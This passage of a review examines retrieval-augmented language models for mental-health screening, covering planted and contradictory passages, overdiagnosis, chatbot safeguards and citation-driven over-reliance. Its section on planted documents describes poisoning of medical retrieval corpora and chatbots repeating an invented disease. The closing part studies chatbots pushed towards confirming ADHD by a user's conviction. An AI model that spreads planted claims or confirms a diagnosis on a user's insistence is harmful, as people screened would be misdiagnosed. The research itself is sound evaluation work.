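All of these question-and-answer studies depend on known answers. Experts can check a dose of ibuprofen against the literature, and Vollmer and colleagues could check a recommendation against the guideline. The fall in invented content from 42% to 4% therefore concerns clinical errors, such as misstating what a guideline recommends, and is not evidence about invented facts about a person.

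Poor search results may matter less in screening than they did for Kim and colleagues. A diagnostic manual is much smaller than PubMed or Wikipedia, so a search limited to it should find the relevant criteria more often, as happened with the search of the mouth-cancer guideline. But a strong model has probably learned those criteria already, so retrieving them would help it less.

Omissions are more likely to carry over, because they seem to depend less on the subject than on how a model handles a prompt full of passages. A model that would have mentioned past mania from memory might leave it out after reading several passages about depression. Researchers could test for this with Kim and colleagues' method by listing what a good report on each post must contain. For the invented post, the list would include the three symptoms the writer describes, "duration not stated" and "past mania not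 stated". Counting how many of these statements appear in the model's reports with and without retrieval would show whether the clinical text makes the model more or less likely to point out missing information.

In one part of Kim and colleagues' study, the models read 2,019 notes from real patients' hospital dermatology consultations, up to the doctor's assessment, and listed the likely diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B put a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with ordinary retrieval and 54.7% with the repaired version. For Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary retrieval made no clear difference and the repaired version added 5.3 percentage points. In a blinded review of 40 of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, with or without retrieval.

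The dermatology test suggests that retrieved knowledge can help a weak model interpret a good description of a patient. The notes contained a clinician's history and a description of the skin, which posts lack. All the patients had seen a dermatologist in hospital, so the test couldn't measure false alarms among healthy people.

Checking quotations transfers most directly to screening, since a system can quote a person's posts as easily as a guideline. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes an automated version for clinical answers. Software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the cited source, and a language model validated against human judgements decides whether the quotation fully supports the claim. In screening, the second step would also have to establish whose feelings the quotation describes, as Manduru and Domeniconi's extra check did.

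*Position*, a 2025 conference paper on retrieval systems that answer patients' questions, argues that literally accurate answers can still mislead by taking facts out of context or omitting important sources. The explanation that quoted a user's urge to self-harm but left out the guitar playing that helped them cope had this fault, and checking each quotation on its own would not have caught it.

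## Tests with irrelevant, wrong or planted material

The irrelevant passages in Kim and colleagues' study came from an ordinary search, so the team couldn't control how misleading they were. Other researchers choose the passages themselves, make some of them wrong, and measure how the answers change.

### A therapy manual without the right pages

Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested language models on the guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in which patients write about a trauma. They prepared 33 questions with psychologists: 18 multiple-choice, 10 yes-or-no and 5 open. Each model answered every question under three conditions:

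- **Correct context.** The prompt contained the three guideline passages closest to the question.
- **Correct context plus noise.** The same three passages appeared in random order among others that looked similar but missed the point.
- **Incorrect context.** The prompt contained plausible passages from related parts of the guidelines, without the ones that held the answer.

The incorrect passages were irrelevant rather than false. The third condition therefore tests whether a model makes up an answer from material that doesn't contain one, not whether it would accept a false statement.

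Potluri and colleagues don't report how often models followed the wrong material. They give each model one score per question type, not broken down by condition. They say they tested 20 models, but their results table lists 18, of which 13 answered every multiple-choice question correctly. The other five models' scores are all multiples of 1/18, from 4/18 to 17/18. This would be unlikely if each score covered 18 questions under three conditions, so the scores may come from a single condition.

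One paper reports that three models reasoned well even with noisy or misleading passages: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. Reasoning was scored by a second model's confidence that it followed from the retrieved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest (0.903), and Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th of 18 (0.827). The score is also a poor measure of resistance to misleading passages, because a model that reasons faithfully from a wrong passage scores well. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had the third-highest score (0.882), yet it got only four multiple-choice questions right and none of the yes-or-no questions.

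Two clinicians reviewed the answers and found that the models made errors where the guidelines leave room for interpretation. For example, many models answered that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists normally avoid specific feedback but may remark on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible. Applying the DSM criterion "excessive or inappropriate guilt" requires the same kind of interpretation, and including the right page in the prompt doesn't provide it.

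### Passages that contradict what a model knows

Other experiments use false statements, though on general medical questions. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 pairs of real documents that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. The table shows the share of correct answers with different documents in the prompt. A model that always answered "no" would score 73.5%.

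| Model | No document | Correct one | Wrong one | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |

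The two Meditron models are medical versions of the models listed above them. Medical training made Llama much better at resisting wrong documents but made Qwen worse. The prompts told every model to answer from the documents, so some of the wrong answers came from following that instruction.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured the effect of that instruction. They began with medical exam questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then edited one statement in a passage supporting the right answer so that the statement supported a specific wrong option. One version of the prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they looked mistaken, while the other let the model overrule them. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that switched to the planted option on the English questions.

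| Models | Documents come first | Model may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Seven commercial-grade models, average | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four small open models, average | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four models trained to search, average | 49.9% | 40.1% |

The average for the seven larger models, which include the two named above, roughly halved when they were allowed to overrule the documents. This creates a difficulty for designers, because telling a model to rely on the clinical passages is the obvious way to keep its answers grounded. Zhou and colleagues also tested, on two small models, whether the strict instruction made wrong answers more likely to be fixed when the passages were correct, and found no clear gain to offset the extra harm.

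Correct passages still helped GPT-5.6, which answered 91.2% of the questions correctly from memory and 95.8% with the unedited passages when it could overrule them. The edited passages lowered its score by at least 8.9 points. On those figures, retrieval would raise accuracy overall as long as fewer than about a third of the passages were wrong and all the others contained the answer. The second condition is optimistic, because Kim and colleagues' search seldom found what the model needed.

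*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models follow less plausible passages less, although they still use the passages when told not to. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found that models showed very little suspicion of implausible evidence. They took real reports of clinical trials and replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a SIM card, or a poison. Nine models then had to say whether the "treatment" worked better than the alternative, and could answer "uncertain". Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's use of "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average compared with the real treatments. Warnings from a second model that the evidence looked wrong helped only slightly.

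A model that reports what a trial found is arguably doing what it was asked, and Mo and colleagues don't claim that models should reject every odd premise. Screening has a similar but milder problem, because a model asked to apply the criteria in the prompt is unlikely to flag them if they are out of date.

All of these experiments gave the model wrong material every time. They show how a model can fail, but the number of failures in use also depends on how often wrong material gets into the prompt. If 2% of a screening system's prompts contained a plausible false statement, and the model followed it 10% of the time, 20 of every 10,000 verdicts would change. The 2% is invented, and none of these studies measures the real figure for any working system.

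### Planted documents

People can also plant wrong material in a corpus. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models health questions together with helpful documents, harmful ones written by people, or documents that a language model had written to mislead. The misleading documents made the answers much less accurate, but accuracy held up when the prompt also included helpful documents. The researchers put the documents directly in the prompt, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could get the search to return them.

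People reading through the corpus may not catch planted documents. In a small check reported in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two PhD candidates in medicine looked for planted texts among 200 medical texts. Their average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 texts were planted and 0.09 when two were.

Chatbots have repeated planted material outside the laboratory at least once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two research reports in early 2024 about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. One report stated that the whole paper was invented. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and some scientists had cited the reports.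 The case doesn't show whether the chatbots had learned about the condition in training or found it by searching.

A screening system that searches only a diagnostic manual is hard to attack with planted material, because strangers can't add pages to the manual. Systems that take in posts are more exposed. If a knowledge graph grows from social media, as Geng and colleagues' does, anyone who posts can influence what it contains.

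### Two correct manuals that disagree

A corpus can also mislead even when every passage in it is accurate. Ge and colleagues' corpus includes parts of both the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, whose rules for a depressive episode differ. Both require five symptoms, but the ICD-11 has a list of ten because it counts hopelessness about the future separately, while the DSM-5 treats hopelessness as one way that low mood can show itself.

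Someone who has spent two weeks with low mood, poor sleep, fatigue, trouble concentrating and a sense that nothing will improve has five symptoms under the ICD-11, enough to reach the threshold for a depressive episode, but only four under the DSM-5, which also requires five. If a model's prompt contains both lists, the model could count symptoms by one and cite the other. A clinician who checked the quotation would find it accurate, even though the count came from the other list.

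The DSM-5 and the DSM-5-TR cover depression the same way but differ on grief. The DSM-5-TR made prolonged grief disorder a full diagnosis, which for adults requires at least a year since the death, while the ICD-11 requires at least six months. A system with all three manuals could therefore retrieve three different answers about someone who is still grieving intensely after eight months.

None of the experiments above tests models on genuine passages from competing manuals. The closest test is in the last two columns of the *HealthContradict* table, where one of the two documents is wrong. GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second, so the order in which a search returns passages from two manuals might also affect the verdict. The simplest remedy is to use one manual and label every passage with its edition.

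### Does retrieving depression criteria make a model find depression?

A system that always retrieves the criteria for depression would put them in every prompt, whereas outdated or planted passages would affect only some. The criteria offer the model one explanation for poor sleep and tiredness and no alternatives. Shin and colleagues describe an interview that shows the danger of considering only one diagnosis, although it involved no retrieval. The simulated patient had bipolar II disorder, but by the seventh turn Qwen3 was considering only major depression. It then gathered all the evidence needed for that diagnosis and disregarded what contradicted it.

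A direct test would give a model the criteria for an unrelated disorder and check whether its verdicts changed, or compare how often the model flags healthy people when it is given the depression criteria and when it isn't. A literature search found no experiment of either kind. The closest evidence comes from studies without retrieval, and their results conflict.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and applied them all to 189 interviews. Participants whose own questionnaire answers showed few or no symptoms were still flagged by 35% of the raters that ranked people reasonably well. Telling the models to count only symptoms the person had explicitly reported lowered the typical share of people flagged by 27 percentage points. The wording of the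 task can therefore greatly change how many people are flagged, even without any retrieved text.

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, gave four models 106 teaching cases, one of which described a person with no disorder. All four models diagnosed that person with a disorder. This is weak evidence that the models tend to overdiagnose, because it is a single case and the prompt stated that the patient had one or more diagnoses.

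*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 Mini's judgements of 555 interviews about stressful experiences with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. When the model missed an anxiety disorder or PTSD, its explanation often listed the symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping or had support. Retrieved criteria might help in such cases by directing the model back to the symptoms.

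Clinical knowledge in the prompt can also make a model more careful. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, models rated three simulated interviews on 100 items, and clinicians tended to infer more symptoms than the models did. Even on items that could be rated from a transcript, the models chose "not assessable" more often than the clinicians, 19.4% of the time against 11.4%. The best results came from models with the item definitions in their prompts.

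Stronger evidence comes from *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), which turned the decision trees in a DSM handbook into yes-or-no questions that led a model step by step to a diagnosis. Compared with asking for diagnoses directly, this raised GPT-4o's positive predictive value from 40.4% to 65.3% but lowered its sensitivity from 76.7% to 70.9%. However, the trees are designed to rule disorders out as well as in, unlike a list of depression criteria. The cases were also tidy teaching examples, and in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026), Sarma says to expect much worse performance in the real world.

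Whether retrieved criteria make a model lean probably depends on what else is in the prompt. To find out, researchers could have each model judge the same people five times, with:

1. no added text
2. the criteria for depression
3. the criteria for an unrelated disorder, such as an eating disorder
4. text of the same length on a neutral subject, such as dental care
5. the criteria for several disorders, with a reminder that the person may have none.

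Each time, the model would name the person's disorder, with "none" as an explicit option. If the second condition produced more diagnoses of depression among healthy people than the fourth, the criteria would be biasing the model towards depression. If the third produced more diagnoses of eating disorders, the model would be following whatever it was shown. The sample should also include people with depression, because criteria that increase diagnoses equally among healthy and depressed people only lower the threshold for diagnosis.

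Zhu and colleagues' interviews would suit this test, since roughly 270 of the participants had no current disorder. A sample of that size is useful if the model judges the same people with and without the depression criteria. If adding the criteria led it to flag 22 healthy people it had previously cleared, and to clear 8 it had flagged, false alarms would rise by about five percentage points, and chance alone would seldom produce such an uneven split. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several wordings, because Lin found that reversing the order of the answer letters typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 points.

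## Studies with patients' records, clinicians and working services

Most of the experiments so far used posts, research interviews or invented cases. Kim and colleagues used real patients' notes, but from dermatology. The broadest survey of clinical evidence, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), found 66 studies of general-purpose models in a search up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used constructed cases, 22 ran models on existing records or transcripts, and only seven were prospective, meaning that researchers collected data as people used the model.

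### A meta-analysis that leaves retrieval out

Of the 66 studies, 29 dealt with screening and diagnosis. Of these, 14 were retrospective, 13 used constructed cases and two were prospective. In one of the prospective studies, a GPT-based conversation agreed closely with clinicians' diagnoses of depression and did better than the Patient Health Questionnaire, but the sample was very small. In the other, a model rated the sentiment of people's brief written answers, and the ratings predicted short-term worsening of depression, which may help with monitoring but isn't a diagnosis.

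The review can't show whether grounding helps, because its rules excluded systems that use retrieval. At least three of the included studies added outside knowledge anyway, but none of them is about screening. One retrieved information to support prescribing, one put a treatment guideline in the prompt, and one added a knowledge base on cognitive behavioural therapy. The rules also excluded social-media data with no link to a clinical decision, which most research on screening uses.

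Leung and colleagues pooled sensitivity and specificity from eight studies, separately for three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They don't report overall accuracy. The last column of the table applies their figures to a population in which 5% of people have the condition.

| Model | Estimates pooled | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Positive predictive value at 5% |
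|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 83% (38–97%) | 77% (52–91%) | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 70% (13–97%) | 96% (95–96%) | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 61% (33–82%) | 94% (88–96%) | 35% |

GPT-4 found the most cases, but five out of six of its flags would be wrong, and even that estimate is uncertain. The paper's prediction intervals, which show where the result of a new study would probably fall, run from 2% to 100% for GPT-4's sensitivity and from 10% to 99% for its specificity. The pooled figures therefore give almost no indication of how the model would do in a particular clinic. GPT-3.5's specificity looks much more certain than it should, because its prediction interval is as narrow as its confidence interval even though the four estimates behind it differed by more than chance would explain.

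The pooled studies also cover different conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk) and different tasks. One study used a model to detect depression in hospital notes, where a clinician may already have recorded the diagnosis. Another used a model to detect post-traumatic stress in women's accounts of childbirth, a task closer to screening, and the model's sensitivity was low.

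Some studies that used constructed cases found that models did worse on disorders whose diagnosis depends on when symptoms began and how they developed, such as peripartum depression and acute stress disorder. Retrieved criteria would give a model the timing rules, but the dates have to come from the patient. Leung and colleagues rate the certainty of the screening evidence as low.

### A treatment guideline in the prompt

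In *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) wrote 50 sets of cases describing people with bipolar depression. For each set, experts in the disorder chose the five best next medicines and five that would be poor or harmful. GPT-4 Turbo then ranked its own five best, both with and without an excerpt from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' 2023 guideline in its prompt.

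With the guideline, the model put the experts' best choice first in 508 of 1,000 cases. Mass General, the hospital where Perlis works, describes the agreement with experts as modest but reports that the model did significantly better with the guideline than without it, and better than a sample of community clinicians. Some of the model's suggestions were still inappropriate. The prompt without the guideline was also shorter in other ways, so the guideline excerpt may not account for the whole gain.

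This setting suits grounding in ways that screening rarely does. Recommendations about medicines change, a 2023 guideline may not have been in the model's training data, and each case already contained the facts needed to apply it.

### An ICD-11 search tool and a casebook

Cremaschi, Ditolve and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the mind*, built LLMind Chat, which suggests diagnoses from a clinician's description of a patient. It searches 719 entries from the ICD-11 and its companion manual of clinical descriptions, then adds the four closest to the prompt for Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Each entry covers one disorder and keeps its criteria and exclusions together, so the system doesn't retrieve symptoms without the exclusions.

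Cremaschi and colleagues tested LLMind on 104 cases from a casebook that accompanies the DSM-5-TR, using the casebook's diagnoses as the standard. Its first diagnosis was right in 52.4% of cases. Four psychologists and psychotherapists from the team's professional network also scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.761. The team calls this an accuracy of 76%, but the raters gave about half a point for a wrong diagnosis of a similar kind. A system that was right in 52.4% of cases and named a related disorder in the rest would also average 0.76.

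An ablation study normally removes one part of a system at a time, but the paper's ablation study keeps the retrieval and changes the language model. With the same ICD-11 entries, four smaller models were right in 16.5% to 27.2% of cases. The team also compared LLMind with three models specialised for medicine or mental health, which were right in 5% to 7% of cases, and credits the difference to the diagnostic manuals. But those models also differ from Gemma 2 in size and training, and the smaller models' results show how much accuracy depends on the model. Running Gemma 2 on the same cases without the ICD-11 entries would have measured what retrieval adds.

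One case printed in the paper describes a 33-year-old woman with depressed mood, angry outbursts, superficial self-cutting and three hospital stays after overdoses. LLMind diagnosed borderline personality disorder, and the paper counts the answer as correct. LLMind's reasons included substance use and chronic feelings of emptiness, but the case mentions overdoses, not substance use or emptiness. Both appear in the manuals' text on the borderline pattern, which LLMind can search, so the model may have presented retrieved criteria as facts about the patient. It could also have learned the criteria in training. LLMind also gave the code for personality disorder in general instead of the one for the borderline pattern.

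The raters compared only the diagnosis with the casebook, so invented reasons would not have lowered LLMind's score. Cremaschi and colleagues argue that clinicians would use the tool as a second opinion and evaluate its suggestions. A clinician who had interviewed this woman could strike out the substance use, but someone reviewing a flag on a stranger's posts would have to read the posts first.

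Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, built a similar tool that searches a database of DSM-5-TR disorders and symptoms. Seven mental-health professionals tested its usability, which is enough to find out whether clinicians can work with the tool but too few to measure how often it misleads them.

### Clinical knowledge used in training

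*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 existing models on 712 anonymised records of real psychiatric patients. Two senior psychiatrists independently labelled each record under ICD-11, with chance-corrected agreement above 0.8. The models chose one of 16 categories and one of 76 disorders for each record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right disorder in 59.7% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 54.5%. On records of mood disorders, they scored only 40% and 38%.

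The team's own 14-billion-parameter model, MentalSeek-Dx, reached 70.1%. It uses a knowledge base that the team wrote with psychiatrists, but mainly during training. Software fetched entries from this knowledge base while another model, DeepSeek-R1, assigned a disorder to each of 15,000 further patient records. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote each record to fit the disorder it had chosen and wrote diagnostic reasoning to train MentalSeek-Dx.

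As described, the finished MentalSeek-Dx model doesn't search the knowledge base when it reads a new record, although the test prompts include short definitions of the 16 categories. Its approach is therefore closer to fine-tuning than to retrieval, so a clinician can't look up a retrieved passage behind a statement.

Sun and colleagues report how accurately the 14-billion-parameter model named the disorder at each stage of training:

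| Version | Right disorder |
|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen2.5-14B) | 29.9% |
| Trained on cases without the reasoning steps | 47.4% |
| Trained with the reasoning steps | 64.5% |
| Further training with rewards for correct steps | 70.1% |

The reasoning steps clearly helped, but the table doesn't include a version trained without the knowledge base. Its contribution could be large or negligible.

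The rewriting is a weakness because DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to remove or adjust any symptoms and history unrelated to the disorder it had chosen. On the 712 test records, it named the right disorder only 55.2% of the time. It may have done better with the knowledge base, but some of the 15,000 labels must be wrong. If it labelled a bipolar patient as depressed, the rewriting could delete the past manic episode that contradicted the label. MentalSeek-Dx still did well on the test records, so such errors can't have ruined the training, but a model trained on records without conflicting evidence gets little practice in noticing it.

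The team also excluded incomplete assessments, ambiguous conclusions and patients with more than one disorder from the test records. Every remaining patient had exactly one disorder, so the test did not measure false alarms or whether a model would indicate that it lacked information.

Psychiatrists also reviewed 360 wrong answers, 20 from each of the 18 existing models. In 25% of them, the model had identified the symptoms but reasoned from them to the wrong diagnosis. In 22%, it had listed several possible diagnoses and missed the right one, and in 21% it had overlooked symptoms. Retrieved criteria might help with the first two kinds of error. They are less likely to help a model that overlooks what is already in the record, as GPT-OSS-120B did with a patient's repeated hospital stays for depression.

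Twelve medical experts then rated the reasoning of four models without knowing which model produced it, and MentalSeek-Dx did best. One of their four scales, "evidence strength", measured whether the reasoning rests on guidelines, consensus or reliable research. A model could score well on that scale and still describe the patient wrongly.

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 9,923 inpatient records. Running one model on records like these with and without retrieved criteria would be a much stronger test of retrieval than 104 textbook cases. It still couldn't measure false alarms among people who are well, because the records all come from psychiatric inpatients.

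### Chatbots that draw on a library

Some mental-health chatbots already use retrieval. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots from 11 countries. Fine-tuning was the most common safety measure, and four of the chatbots used retrieval:

| Chatbot | What it retrieves | How the model uses it |
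|---|---|---|
| Generative version of Woebot | Answers from the company's library of psychological education | Fills gaps only when the library can't answer the question |
| Ana | Answers from a collection curated by experts | Rephrases them if the match is close enough, and otherwise converses more freely |
| TeaBot | Material for questioning unhelpful thoughts | Holds back when a classifier isn't confident enough |
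| VCounselor | Structured entries from the DSM-5 | Uses them to guide its replies |

Woebot's designers also added a classifier that checks every message before the search begins and a filter that checks the replies, so participants never saw unconstrained output from the model.

In the first three chatbots, retrieval grounds the advice given to the user. If someone writes "I haven't slept properly for weeks", the system can find a sleep exercise that experts have approved and put it into friendly words. The exercise comes from an identifiable source, and a clinician can check it once for all users. No library can confirm a judgement about one user, such as "you have insomnia", so a chatbot could give only approved advice and still be wrong about the person it is advising.

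The judgement that a user may be in danger usually comes from a different part of the system. Therabot, another chatbot in the review, uses a separate model to screen messages for signs of a crisis. When a system built by Vossen and colleagues detects a high-risk topic, it bypasses ChatGPT and gives a prepared reply with crisis lines. Improving the library would not make either detector more accurate.

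VCounselor comes closest to grounding a judgement because it matches users' words to DSM-5 entries. Like any system that links everyday language to clinical terms, it depends on matching them correctly.

HopeBot screens people for depression without retrieval. Its prompt contains the PHQ-9's questions, their order and the scoring rules, and discourages the model from departing from the script. Because HopeBot asks about all nine symptoms, it collects facts about the person that a search of the DSM can't provide. It runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, but giving a questionnaire requires little clinical knowledge.

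*Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* describes a chatbot that teaches people about schizophrenia from a fixed set of sources, with further prompts used to judge its replies. The chatbot kept to its sources far more easily when they concerned medication than social stigma. Texts on medication are concrete, whereas conversations about stigma soon turn to the user's own life, which the sources don't cover.

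Olisaeloka and colleagues also found reports of failures, including missed suicidal thoughts and inaccurate clinical information. Human oversight was limited, most plans for referring people in a crisis were underdeveloped, and few studies monitored harms systematically. Only one of the 21 studies examined a chatbot in routine use.

### Counting false alarms and missed cases

No company or health service seems to have published counts of false alarms, referrals and missed cases for a working screening service that uses retrieval or a knowledge graph. The closest evidence is the test by Wysa's researchers on real user messages, in which retrieval made one model far more prone to false flags. But they measured agreement with therapists' categories, not what happened to the people who wrote the messages.

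False alarms are the easiest of these outcomes to count. If reviewers speak to everyone a service flags, they can work out what share of the flags were right. Clare R, one of the chatbots in the review, deliberately flags too much potentially harmful content and passes it to people to check.

Missed cases are much harder to count. Suppose again that a program screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom are depressed, and flags 2,300, including 400 of the 500. Reviewers who check only the flags never learn about the other 100. To estimate that number, clinicians would have to interview a random sample of the 7,700 people without a flag, of whom only 1.3% are depressed. If they interviewed 400, they would find about five missed cases. With so few, the total missed could plausibly be from 30 to 220, which would put sensitivity between about 64% and 93%.

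Finding out whether retrieval helps would take less work. The service could run the same model on everyone's text twice, with and without retrieval. Clinicians would then assess only the people on whom the two versions disagreed, without knowing which version had flagged them. People on whom the versions agree add equally to each version's errors, so they don't affect the comparison. If the versions disagreed about 500 of the 10,000 people, 500 interviews would show how many more cases one version found than the other, and how many more false alarms it raised.

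## Risks for the people who are screened

Adding retrieval to a screening program changes its error rates and also attaches passages from a diagnostic manual to its flags. If the program searches people's own words, the service has to keep a searchable copy of them.

### A wrong verdict with a good citation

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* describes a test of how citations affect clinicians. First, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

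How they responded to CORA depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| Situation | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

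The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the study did not control which citations looked supportive. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who found a wrong answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Randomly pairing right and wrong answers with good citations, irrelevant citations or no citations would show whether the citations themselves persuaded the physicians.

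Reading the citations did help to expose errors. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of them found a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the rest. Of its 24 wrong answers, 11 had a citation that most raters found supportive. A reader who distrusted every answer without a supportive citation would have caught the other 13 but also doubted 25 right answers.

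*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. This result is more favourable to sources than the CORA study's, but the two are compatible because the CORA study had no answers without citations for comparison. Sources may help on average, because many wrong answers have visibly poor ones, but still mislead people when a wrong answer has a source that looks good.

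In screening, a wrong verdict can easily have a source that looks good. The DSM would have supported the "sadness" that the models found in the house-call post, and only the post itself could show that the sadness was the husband's. The CORA study may understate this problem in two ways. It hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, whereas a screening report would probably name the DSM, which carries authority. It also required physicians to rate every citation before giving a final answer, which few clinics would enforce.

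Still, a verdict with reasons is easier to check than a label alone. In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) propose a system that combines a classifier's output with retrieved guidelines and the patient's history in a short summary for the clinician. They argue that cited passages make the reasoning traceable, but they did not test the system with clinicians. A citation is also weak evidence that a passage is relevant, since Kim and colleagues found that fewer than half of the retrieved passages their models cited were relevant.

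The most useful evidence to show is the person's own words beside each criterion, or "not stated" where there are none. The CORA paper suggests other safeguards, such as a warning when the search found little and a label showing whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Clinicians could record their own impression before seeing the verdict, as the physicians did, so they notice when it changes their mind.

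Quoting people's words also gives them something specific to dispute. Someone told only "moderate depression" can do little but disagree, but if they also see "insomnia" with the quotation "Slept three hours again", they can explain that they have a newborn baby. The writer of the house-call post could point out whose misery she was describing. The DSM passage matters less here, because few people would dispute that insomnia can be a symptom of depression. None of this helps people who never learn that a program has flagged them.

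### Ordinary distress matched to a symptom list

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which evaluates language models as counsellors, uses the term "overpathologizing" for describing normal emotions in clinical terms. In its milder examples, the counsellor speculates about a diagnosis. In the most severe, the counsellor recommends a full psychiatric evaluation on limited evidence. A screening flag is similar in that it is designed to prompt further assessment on limited evidence. This can be reasonable in a clinic, where the person has agreed to the screen and someone will carry out the assessment. A stranger whose post is flagged may not have agreed to be screened, and there may be no one to assess them.

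Several recent studies measured how readily models label people as having a disorder or serious distress when others do not. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Members of each group rated the distress in posts from their group's community as none, mild, or moderate and above. The table shows how often other raters gave higher or lower ratings than these group members.

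| Rater | Rated distress too high | Rated distress too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The open models (Olmo, Ministral and Qwen) did worst on the posts that matter most for false alarms, those where the community saw no distress or mild distress. They rated only 31% to 44% of these posts correctly, and most of their wrong ratings were too high. GPT-5 and Gemini also rated these posts too high, though GPT-5's ratings look balanced overall. Claude Opus 4 did not, but it missed more of the serious distress. All of these models have newer successors.

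The insiders' ratings are impressions, not diagnoses. Another language model helped select most of the posts for signs of distress, so they may contain more emotional language than ordinary posts.

The models made these errors even though their prompts defined the severity levels. Aquilina and colleagues found two common patterns in the written reasoning of two open models. The models treated an emotional phrase as proof of a severity level regardless of its context. They also interpreted ordinary circumstances as the "functional impairment" mentioned in the definitions, with no support in the text. Retrieved DSM criteria could lead to the same mistake, because they also require distress or impairment. This part of the study is exploratory, since a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its label.

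A user's own belief can also push a model towards a diagnosis. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, wrote 24 scenarios about adults who suspect they have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each scenario had two five-message versions that opened the same way. In one, the later messages added clinical information, such as whether the problems began in childhood. In the other, the user only became more convinced, citing a positive online screening test and online ADHD content, and finally asked for confirmation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, answered every message twice.

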